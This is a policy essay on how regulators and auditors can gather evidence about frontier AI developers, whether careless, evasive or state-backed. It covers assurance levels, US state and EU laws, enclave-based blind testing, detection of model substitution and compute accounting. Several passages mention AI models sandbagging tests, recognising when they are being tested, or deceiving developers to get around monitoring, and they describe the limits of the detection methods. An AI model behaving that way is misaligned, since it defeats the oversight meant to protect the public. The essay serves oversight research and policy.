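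An AI regulator would need to change the SEC's penalty tiers before copying them, because they keep careless violations in the lowest tier however much damage follows. An investor who loses money through someone else's carelessness can sue for compensation, but no payment could make up for a careless mistake that helped someone start an epidemic.

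## What evidence can an overseer demand from a negligent firm?

A careless mistake at an AI developer could do as much harm as a lie, but it is much easier to find. A negligent firm's records may be wrong or incomplete, but nobody has arranged them to fool the overseer. If two records conflict, the overseer has a clue, and the people who wrote them will usually help to explain it.

Suppose a developer has published a safety framework, which sets out how it tests its models and which results would stop a release. In it, the developer promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons, with the model's safety filters switched off, and to have a committee approve the results before release. An overseer can ask for the checklists from the last five releases and compare them with that promise. The overseer might find that the committee's approval for one release is dated two days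 after the release, and that the test log for another lists a version of the model that was three weeks out of date. An engineer might say in an interview that the team left the filters on because nobody had told them to switch them off. A firm trying to evade oversight would have corrected the records and told the engineer what to say.

Re-running tests catches mistakes that don't appear in the paperwork, such as a script that cut off the model's longer answers and so lowered its score. The overseer needn't repeat every test. If a developer has run 40 tests and botched eight, re-running 13 at random gives a 97% chance of including at least one of the eight. If it has botched only one, the chance of including it falls to about a third. The overseer should therefore repeat the test that decided the release and sample from the rest.

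Interviews also help an overseer learn what nobody wrote down. A careless firm may not know how many versions of its models are running. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company that can't account for its own computing power may not understand its own activities, or may be trying to mislead its auditors. An overseer that assumes negligence accepts the innocent explanation, so its checks are reliable only if the firm really is negligent and not deceptive.

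### What the first two assurance levels buy

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues roughly estimated the cost of such checks. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) measure how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company, not how safe the company is, so a high-level audit could establish with great confidence that a company's precautions are terrible. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 are meant mainly to find errors, while those at AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to deal with deception.

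| | AAL-1 (limited assurance) | AAL-2 (moderate assurance) |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least |
| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more |
| Access to models | Several versions of one system through an ordinary software interface, with safety filters on or off | Partial access to the insides of key systems, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use |
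| Access to the company | Written statements, an organisation chart, interviews with key staff | Detailed safety arguments, records of decisions and past incidents, interviews across departments |
| What it can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined, cherry-picked test results |
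| What it can't detect | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |

An AAL-1 auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that one particular system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions wouldn't call this an audit.

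AAL-1 is too weak even for many careless firms. An auditor at this level could notice that a developer has no record of the test it promised, but would probably miss that its engineers ran the test with the filters on. AAL-2 is the first level at which an auditor can reliably compare what a company wrote with what its staff did.

At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests and look for signs of sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it could. They also compare statistical signatures of the model they examined with those of the model customers are using, which would expose a firm that had tested the wrong version. The auditors still assume the company is honest, although some of these checks could also catch a dishonest firm, since a company may cherry-pick its test results on purpose.

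Brundage and colleagues give these price estimates "with very high uncertainty". Even at twice their figure, an AAL-2 audit would cost a developer with $500 million in annual sales only 0.4% of a year's revenue. A shortage of qualified auditors may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. Companies had already tried AAL-1 assessments when the paper came out, and Brundage and colleagues estimated that AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of 2026 if the industry invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

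An audit can also go out of date quickly. A developer can connect its model to a new tool or loosen a filter while the model stays the same, and either change may make the product more dangerous. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They suggest checking a company's management once or twice a year, its major decisions as they happen, and the behaviour of its products continuously.

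### Duties under the state laws

California, New York and Illinois have written some of these demands into law. The texts are *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian act from the AGORA database; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of SB 315 from before its final passage.

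The laws share most of their wording. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the reason for the change. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. The table shows the main differences between the laws.

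| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it has happened | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
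| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register, name their main owners, and pay the cost of running the scheme.

Incident reports ought to be among the best evidence of carelessness, but the laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts even without an injury, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

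A developer could therefore discover that an outsider had copied its best model and have no duty under these provisions to report it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. This spares companies some paperwork, but the state loses most of its information about near misses, which are more common than disasters and reveal the same bad habits. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter on this point, giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of its weights.

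### Enforcement so far

New York and Illinois can't penalise anyone until their laws take effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the law created an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. That office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

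EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office has since opened registration for large developers, with a deadline of 1 January. On 17 November the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit that can take offenders to court. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) says the unit will also investigate potential harms from AI and help develop policy.

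Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the incident reports it receives, with the companies' names removed. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The summaries should show roughly how much evidence the law is producing.

The European Commission has broader powers over general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Its AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer. If these aren't enough to establish whether the developer is complying, the office can test the model or appoint independent experts to test it, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

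Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers for breaking the rules, refusing access to a model, or supplying information that is "incorrect, incomplete or misleading". The fine can reach 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds for a fine include both ways a nuclear declaration can fail, by being incorrect or by being incomplete.

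### Which adversary did lawmakers plan for?

California and New York planned mainly for negligent firms. In its opening findings, California's legislature notes that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. It complains that some developers' reporting isn't "consistent and sufficient", but doesn't accuse any of them of lying.

Both states ban false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the firm made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A diligent firm that makes an understandable mistake is therefore safe, but a firm is liable if it lies or if it carelessly makes an unreasonable mistake. Both kinds of liable firm face the same maximum penalty, which is $1 million for a first violation, although a court may treat a lie as more severe within that limit. The SEC's scale, by contrast, allows five times as much for a company's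 fraud as for its carelessness.

Both legislatures considered tougher rules and abandoned them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A later California Legislature analysis shows that amendments removed the audit requirement. The maximum penalty in California fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the good-faith exemption was also added late.

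New York's bill went through similar changes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the sponsor originally wanted developers to hire outside auditors, but an amendment removed that requirement. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the final changes also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation (previously $10 million) and $3 million for each later one (previously $30 million). The resulting laws work well only on firms that intend to obey them. This doesn't prove that legislators trusted the developers, since they may have had other reasons for the changes, such as cost.

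Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes Illinois's audits as a move from transparency to verification, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls them a significant step beyond the other two states. The auditor will have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls.

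The Illinois bill still looks like a law for negligent firms. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer can forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes away, and it can redact the report to protect trade secrets or security before sending it to the state. Illinois relies on developers to be honest with the auditor, though not to notice their own mistakes. An Illinois audit could resemble AAL-2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale in its study of the company's records and management. But the bill doesn't expressly require the auditor to repeat any tests, so a less ambitious auditor might do much less.

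The penalty would also do little to deter a calculating firm. Latham & Watkins confirm that the signed Illinois act kept the $1 million maximum penalty for a first violation. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost about the same, so a firm that skipped its first audit might save as much as it lost in fines. Most companies would still rather avoid the publicity, and later violations carry higher penalties.

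The EU can treat a developer as either negligent or evasive. Like California, it usually starts from what developers report about themselves, but the AI Office can check for itself if it doubts them. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules "intentionally or negligently", with the same maximum in both cases. That maximum is €300 million for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion. Suppose hiding a failed test were worth €100 million to this developer if undetected, and detection always led to the maximum fine. Hiding it would then lose money on average once the chance of detection exceeded 25%. With a fine of €1 million, the chance would have to exceed 99%.

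### What makes routine checking work

Other industries have had routine inspections for decades. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compared seven US schemes that make companies follow security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The study also included interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

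A study of schemes that set security requirements for companies concluded that a scheme needs clear requirements, ways to check and enforce compliance, and an organisation with enough authority, money and expertise to run it. When any of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security had more gaps. The study also recommends setting requirements in proportion to a company's risk and capacity to meet them, and consulting those affected. It concerns protection against thieves and saboteurs, and companies mostly want that protection to work, so its lessons apply better to negligent firms than to evasive ones.

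Judged by these findings, the requirements are the weakest part of the state laws. The schemes in the study enforce common standards, but under the state laws each AI developer writes its own framework and is liable for breaking it. This gives developers a reason to promise less, because a promise to run a named test before every release is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate testing". They do, however, have to justify any material change in public. New York may be able to fix part of this, since its financial regulator can make further rules on reporting and publication.

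Enforcement is a problem too. Mitch and colleagues outline a possible federal scheme in which inspectors could give a company a corrective action plan, a list of faults to put right. Only a company that failed to improve would face rising penalties or an order to suspend operations. This approach is suited to negligent firms, which will generally fix a fault once someone points it out. The state laws rely on lawsuits instead. Under the Illinois bill, the auditor can recommend improvements, but the developer doesn't have to adopt them.

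Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches. A federal scheme would be the most effective but also the most burdensome, with in-person inspections, quarterly risk reports and attempts by government hackers to break in. A second approach would impose standards only on developers that want to sell to the federal government. Under a third, the industry would certify its own members, which would cost companies less but probably lead to weaker standards. The last relies on voluntary cooperation and would improve security only in places. The study doesn't choose between them, because the right choice depends on how dangerous frontier AI turns out to be. The second and third approaches are weak against negligent firms because companies have to opt in, and the most careless may be the least likely to do so.

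### Are these audits just box-ticking?

Critics of audits worry that companies will learn to produce the documents auditors ask for without becoming any safer. Auditors prefer documents because they are easy to check, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has little reason to look further. The result could be worse than no audit, since the public would trust a company that had only filled in its forms correctly. Brundage and colleagues list high quality standards for auditors among the things their proposal needs in order to avoid this.

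The objection is strong against AAL-1, where the auditor mostly reads what the company provides, and against audits of compliance with a vague framework. It is weaker against AAL-2, because a company can't pass a repeated test by filling in a form. An auditor who asks five engineers how they ran the test will also soon find out whether the written procedure resembles what they did.

Box-ticking also does some good at a careless firm. An engineer who has to sign a statement that the safety filters were off during the test will probably check. This kind of audit isn't designed to catch liars, who would sign without checking.

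Regulators could test how well the audits work by planting mistakes for the auditors to find. With the developer's agreement, a regulator could add 20 realistic mistakes to a copy of the developer's records, such as a wrong version number or a missing approval. If the auditors found 12 of them, they would be catching about 60% of such mistakes. If they also found nine real mistakes, the records probably contained about 15, and the auditors missed about six. This estimate assumes that the real mistakes are about as easy to find as the planted ones, which is plausible if they are accidents but not if somebody hid them.

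## What evidence can an overseer demand from an evasive firm?

An evasive firm can rewrite its records, coach its staff and prepare for its tests, so checks that would expose a careless firm may find nothing wrong. Volkswagen fooled regulators in this way for years. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in some of the company's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

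The researchers who discovered the problem weren't looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean, so it decided to test cars sold under the stricter American limits. It awarded West Virginia University $69,387 for the work (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*).

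*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports road tests of a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. The team put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them along routes in California that included freeways, city streets and a mountain road. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. But when the state's laboratory ran the official test on the two Volkswagens, they emitted about half the limit or less.

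The team could rule out some innocent explanations because they had scanned the cars for faults and compared their portable equipment with the laboratory's. The engines were also already warm on the road, which should have lowered their emissions. But a single bad result wouldn't have proved much, since the BMW met the limit on most routes and exceeded it about tenfold on the mountain road.

The tests ended in May 2013. Volkswagen admitted the cheating only in September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a statement by California's air regulator, CARB. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a $2.8 billion criminal fine, a $1.5 billion civil settlement, an outside monitor and charges against six executives and employees. In 1974, Volkswagen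 had settled a lawsuit over earlier test-cheating devices for $120,000, too little to deter it from cheating again.

Because the software recognised the official test, regulators needed a different one that it wouldn't recognise, whether on the road or in a laboratory. To check an evasive firm, an overseer needs evidence from conditions or people that the firm doesn't control. In Wirecard's case, that meant a reply directly from its banks rather than bank documents that Wirecard handed over.

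### Tests the firm can't recognise or watch

An overseer can use a developer's product as an ordinary customer would, which is the nearest equivalent of a road test for AI. It can buy accounts in names the developer doesn't know, spread its questions over several weeks, and compare the answers with the developer's reported scores. This shows what the public receives, costs little beyond subscriptions and staff time, and is possible today. But it can't test unreleased models or show what a model would do without its safety filters. The model might also recognise the questions as a test, as Volkswagen's software did, even if nobody at the developer intended this.

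An auditor needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model. If the auditor sends its questions through the usual software interface, the developer can read them and might then train the model to answer them well, on purpose or by accident.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial designed to prevent this. The trial used a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The developer and the auditor first check a signed record of the enclave's software. Each then sends in its encrypted material, and the enclave runs only code that both have approved. It releases the results and shuts down.

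Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage runs, tested it with questions no model had ever processed, covering weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second set of questions. The method hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from the testers. Trask and colleagues published the method but not the model's scores.

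The trial dealt better with accidental leaks than with a developer determined to cheat. Rewriting all of Google's code for outsiders to inspect would have taken too much work, so some of it stayed hidden. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the record of its software. AVERI knew about the hidden code and accepted the arrangement. An overseer that suspected Google of evasion would want another company to host the enclave and someone else to verify the record. It would also need to know that the model in the enclave was the one Google's customers use.

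### Is the audited model the one people use?

In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model that Meta released. Meta's announcement mentioned this, but the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer. When they added the released model, it ranked much lower. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions, and it denied a separate allegation that it had trained on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

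OpenAI faced a similar complaint. In December 2024 it said that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When o3 came out four months later, Epoch AI, the research group that created the problems, measured about 10%. An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. Epoch AI added that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. The gap may have an innocent explanation, but a customer who relied on the first score would still have expected a better model.

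A developer can also exaggerate its model's performance without changing any score. Trask and colleagues cite research that found that one leading developer tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. If all 27 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations too high. The site's operators replied that every developer was free to submit several versions.

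Even honest developers make it hard to tell which model an audit covered, because they often change a model, its instructions or its filters without changing its name. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then reversed it within four days, and the model's name stayed the same throughout. OpenAI attaches a version marker to some answers. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 observations of this marker from six model names over two months. They found that no name was stable enough to tie an audit to a particular system, even if OpenAI had labelled it with a fixed date.

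An overseer can instead look for signs of substitution in the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, calculates how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. It adjusts for legitimate differences in settings, which affect all the answers together, and then counts the answers that remain very surprising. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 7% across 26 honest services. When a cheaper model supplied 10% of the answers, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. It never detected it in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model.

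These tests generally struggle to tell a model from its close relatives. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained software to distinguish the text of four models from that of compressed, cheaper copies, and it did no better than guessing. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that many identity tests can recognize a model in only one configuration. They may flag an honest provider that has changed its settings, yet accept a modified copy of the advertised model. This is a serious gap for safety, because the modified copy could be one with its safeguards removed. The method in *API-TAIL* also requires the tester to have the advertised model's weights, which the developer of a closed model won't readily hand over.

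Secure hardware can provide stronger evidence. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that audits a model inside a secure enclave, computes a digital fingerprint of its weights, and publishes the fingerprint with the result. When the model later serves customers from another enclave, that enclave does not start if the fingerprint differs. With a small model on ordinary processors, the prototype cost $5.80 for 100,000 tokens (fragments of words), compared with $0.12 on a standard AI chip, and ran about 110 times more slowly. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on AI chips could reduce the overhead to about five times. That is still too expensive for serving every customer, but an overseer could require it for the riskiest uses.

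### Accounting for computing power

An overseer can know which model serves the public without knowing what else the firm has trained. Compute accounting can help the overseer find out. Under the approach described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a developer has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain to commit a violation. A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour.

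Suppose a firm declares 10,000 chips for a quarter of 90 days, or 2,160 hours, which makes 21.6 million chip-hours. The firm's account of how it used them adds up to exactly that total. The overseer re-runs samples of the work, reads the logs and checks customer traffic, and can confirm most of the account. It also writes to cloud companies, and one replies that it rented the firm another 4,000 chips for the whole quarter.

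| Use | Declared (million chip-hours) | Confirmed | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training declared models | 12.0 | 11.4 | 0.6 |
| Serving customers | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Experiments | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Idle or under repair | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Rented chips missing from the declaration | 0 | 0 | 8.6 |
| Total | 21.6 | 19.6 | 10.6 |

If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ an hour, the 2.0 million chip-hours that the overseer couldn't confirm in the firm's own declaration would allow about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a third of 10²⁵, the amount at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The rented chips raise the total to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, enough to train such a model in secret. The firm may have used the rented chips for something harmless, but it now has to show what that was.

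The overseer needed the cloud company's reply because the rented chips were in someone else's building and would not have shown up on the firm's electricity bill. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the declared chips need about 30 gigawatt-hours in the quarter, and another 4,000 chips in the same building would add 12. Electricity records can also miss a site with its own generators, a problem that *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) leaves for future work.

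Detailed power readings may help show what chips are doing. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied readings from meters that the operator doesn't control. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, which gives their power use a rhythm. In simulations where the operator wasn't trying to hide training runs, the method recognised at least 96% of them from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective concealment tested hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of the runs. With this concealment, the operator also needed roughly two to four times as much computing power for the same result. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms, and the method hasn't yet been shown to work on readings from a real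 data centre.

An overseer with the power to question suppliers could start comparing invoices, cloud contracts and electricity bills now if it hired some accountants and engineers. This would expose only large omissions. It could miss the removal of safeguards from an existing model, which takes far fewer chip-hours than the 2 million that were unexplained in the example before the cloud company replied.

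### Short-notice visits

Inspectors who arrive at a day's notice can count the chips in a building, compare serial numbers with the declaration, copy logs, and interview staff before anyone has briefed them. They can't tell what a chip calculated last month by looking at it. A visit takes several people a few days and causes the firm some disruption, so an overseer can make enough visits to keep their timing hard to predict.

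Other regulators already inspect firms unannounced. The European Commission's competition inspectors can seal rooms overnight, and in 2008 the Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million over one broken seal. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one without evidence of a violation by showing that they chose the site under a neutral plan. Random inspections of AI developers could work the same way, but the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't set up a programme for them.

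### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a hidden model that appears in no record, or about an order to change a test score. Their tips are inexpensive to collect, and in other industries tips expose far more frauds than outside audits do. But tips can be mistaken or malicious, so an overseer should treat a tip as a reason to look for other evidence.

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers from punishment for reporting a serious danger to public safety or a breach of the act, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A data-centre technician who notices an unlisted training run may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking but not of dangers that break no law. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the EU, since August 2026,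 the general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has an anonymous reporting channel.

Legal protection does little good if employees think their contracts forbid them to speak. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and would change the agreements. Two months later, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could discourage reports to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed the promise not to criticise from its agreements.

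The SEC also pays for information. If a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the informant receives between 10% and 30% of the money. Copying this formula into the state AI laws would achieve little. A first violation costs a developer at most $1 million, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, which may not compensate a well-paid researcher for the end of a career. A reward fixed in advance and large enough to live on for years would be more persuasive.

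### Compelled documents and refused access

A legal order to hand over documents can reveal what people at the firm knew and when they knew it, which tests and chip counts can't. State attorneys general can already issue subpoenas, and the EU's AI Office can demand documents. Lawyers may need months to read what they receive. The firm usually does the searching itself, and it may destroy damaging records. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*, one of the company's three crimes was obstruction of justice, because employees had deleted documents as investigators approached. An overseer should therefore order a firm to preserve its records before requesting them, and get copies from contractors and cloud companies where it can.

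Sometimes the firm refuses to hand over evidence. Courts can respond to a refusal with an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel to a London goldsmith, who wouldn't return its stones. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

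Modern rules distinguish between carelessness and evasion. If a party to a US federal lawsuit loses electronic records, the court may presume that the records were unfavourable to that party only if it meant to keep them from its opponent. Similarly, if a foreign company doesn't cooperate to the best of its ability with a US investigation into unfairly cheap imports, trade officials may fill the gaps in its evidence with the available facts least favourable to it.

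For an AI overseer, an adverse inference could mean treating a refused test as a failed one. Suppose the overseer puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 20%. Suppose also that firms with dangerous models refuse an outside test half the time, and firms with safe models refuse one time in ten because they worry about their secrets. A refusal then raises that chance to 56% (0.10 divided by 0.18). That would justify delaying the model's release until the firm allows the test, but not fining the firm for fraud.

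Demanding that a firm explain its test results takes an overseer almost no effort, and it worked on Volkswagen, which confessed after regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesels until it did so. But those regulators could stop the cars from going on sale. California, New York and Illinois don't require a licence to release an AI model, so their officials have no approval to withhold.

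### What AAL-3 would add

Brundage and colleagues combine much of this evidence in AAL-3, their first assurance level that tries to deal with deception. A lead auditor stays with the company for several years and brings in specialists. The auditors can examine any system or decision, interview anyone relevant, and read internal messages about safety and security as staff write them. They can also study the inner workings of every model, and they receive training data and detailed compute accounts. Automated tools watch for undisclosed training. Someone other than the company pays the auditors, and an oversight body receives their full reports and can inspect their work. Brundage and colleagues think audits at this level or above could cost several million dollars a year.

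An AAL-3 audit should detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs and important false statements. Brundage and colleagues say it would still miss extremely sophisticated deception, in which the company tampers with the monitoring equipment or several parties work together. It could also miss chips altered before delivery.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 audits might be feasible by early 2027 if large investments began soon. No developer appears to have completed one. Brundage and colleagues reserve unannounced inspections and whistleblower rewards for AAL-4, the level above. Neither needs new technology, so an overseer that suspects a company of lying has good reason to use both much earlier.

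### Do deep audits endanger trade secrets?

Developers object that any outsider with deep access could leak their secrets or take them to a rival. This is a serious concern for model weights, but a much weaker reason to refuse a chip count, an invoice or an interview about whether somebody changed a score. Auditors also have secrets to protect, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluation is hard to trust fully if the evaluators' own privacy isn't protected.

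One solution is for the auditor to read sensitive material in a secure room on the developer's premises, using a computer with no network connection, and take away only agreed notes. American courts use this method in patent cases, where a company's rival may hire the expert who reads its source code. Brundage and colleagues suggest a version in which a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. A secure room is cheap and available now. But an evasive firm could provide selected or altered files, so the auditor should choose which files to see and compare them with copies held elsewhere.

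Secure hardware protects both sides' secrets when the auditor needs to run a model rather than read about it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute. The trial used an old public model and five rows of a biology dataset in place of real secrets. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including little more than one minute of computing. The 2026 trial with Google was the first to protect both a developer's own model and a tester's unpublished questions, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, a post by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software. The encryption slows the chips by less than 5%, and the people who ran the trial found that legal agreements and code review took most of the effort. They used a single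 chip, but the largest models need many.

Confidentiality is therefore a good reason for a developer to ask for a secure room or an enclave, and an overseer should normally agree. A developer that refuses both has a much weaker excuse, and the overseer can fairly count the refusal against it.

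## What evidence can anyone demand from a state-backed developer?

A private firm that refuses an inspection may have to explain itself to a judge, but a government can ignore foreign judges and often has legal ways to keep its secrets from its own. Outsiders therefore have to rely on evidence they can gather without permission and on whatever the government agrees to show them.

### Who has the right to ask?

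Evidence is hardest to demand from a rival state's own project, such as a Chinese army laboratory for Washington or a Pentagon laboratory for Beijing. No treaty obliges either government to admit the other's inspectors. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both accept its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can order inspections, as it did in Iraq in 1991, but the United States and China can each veto such an order.

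Evidence is a little easier to get from a private firm that a foreign state could direct, because a regulator can set conditions for selling in its own market. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, from whom the AI Office can demand documents. But China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work, and its Data Security Law forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. A Chinese developer willing to answer a foreign regulator's questions might still need its government's permission.

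The United States has used market access to secure audit inspections that a foreign government had blocked. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities prevented the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) from inspecting the firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove those companies from American exchanges if the refusal continued. The PCAOB got full access for the first time in 2022, and found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it examined.

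The same threat would be weaker against a developer that gives its models away, because a regulator can't easily exclude a product that anyone can download. The House Homeland Security Committee found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to track.

A government's secret project at home is subject to domestic law, but few people can use it. In the United States, the Defense Department must report its most secret programmes to congressional committees each year, though it can restrict the details of some to the committees' leaders. State AI laws can't bind a federal agency, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

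Courts also defer heavily to the government's claims of secrecy. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it as a state secret without showing it to a judge. Decades later, the families obtained the declassified report, which described maintenance failures, and argued that it contained no real secrets.

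An independent body can check secret work. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants. Its staff have security clearances, and it can inspect the plants and summon witnesses. It can't fine anyone or close a plant, but the energy secretary must respond to its recommendations. No equivalent appears to exist for secret AI projects, although Congress could create one without any foreign government's consent.

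### Testing the models that a state lets out

Anyone with enough chips can test a model whose developer has published its weights. The US government does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the center to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results.

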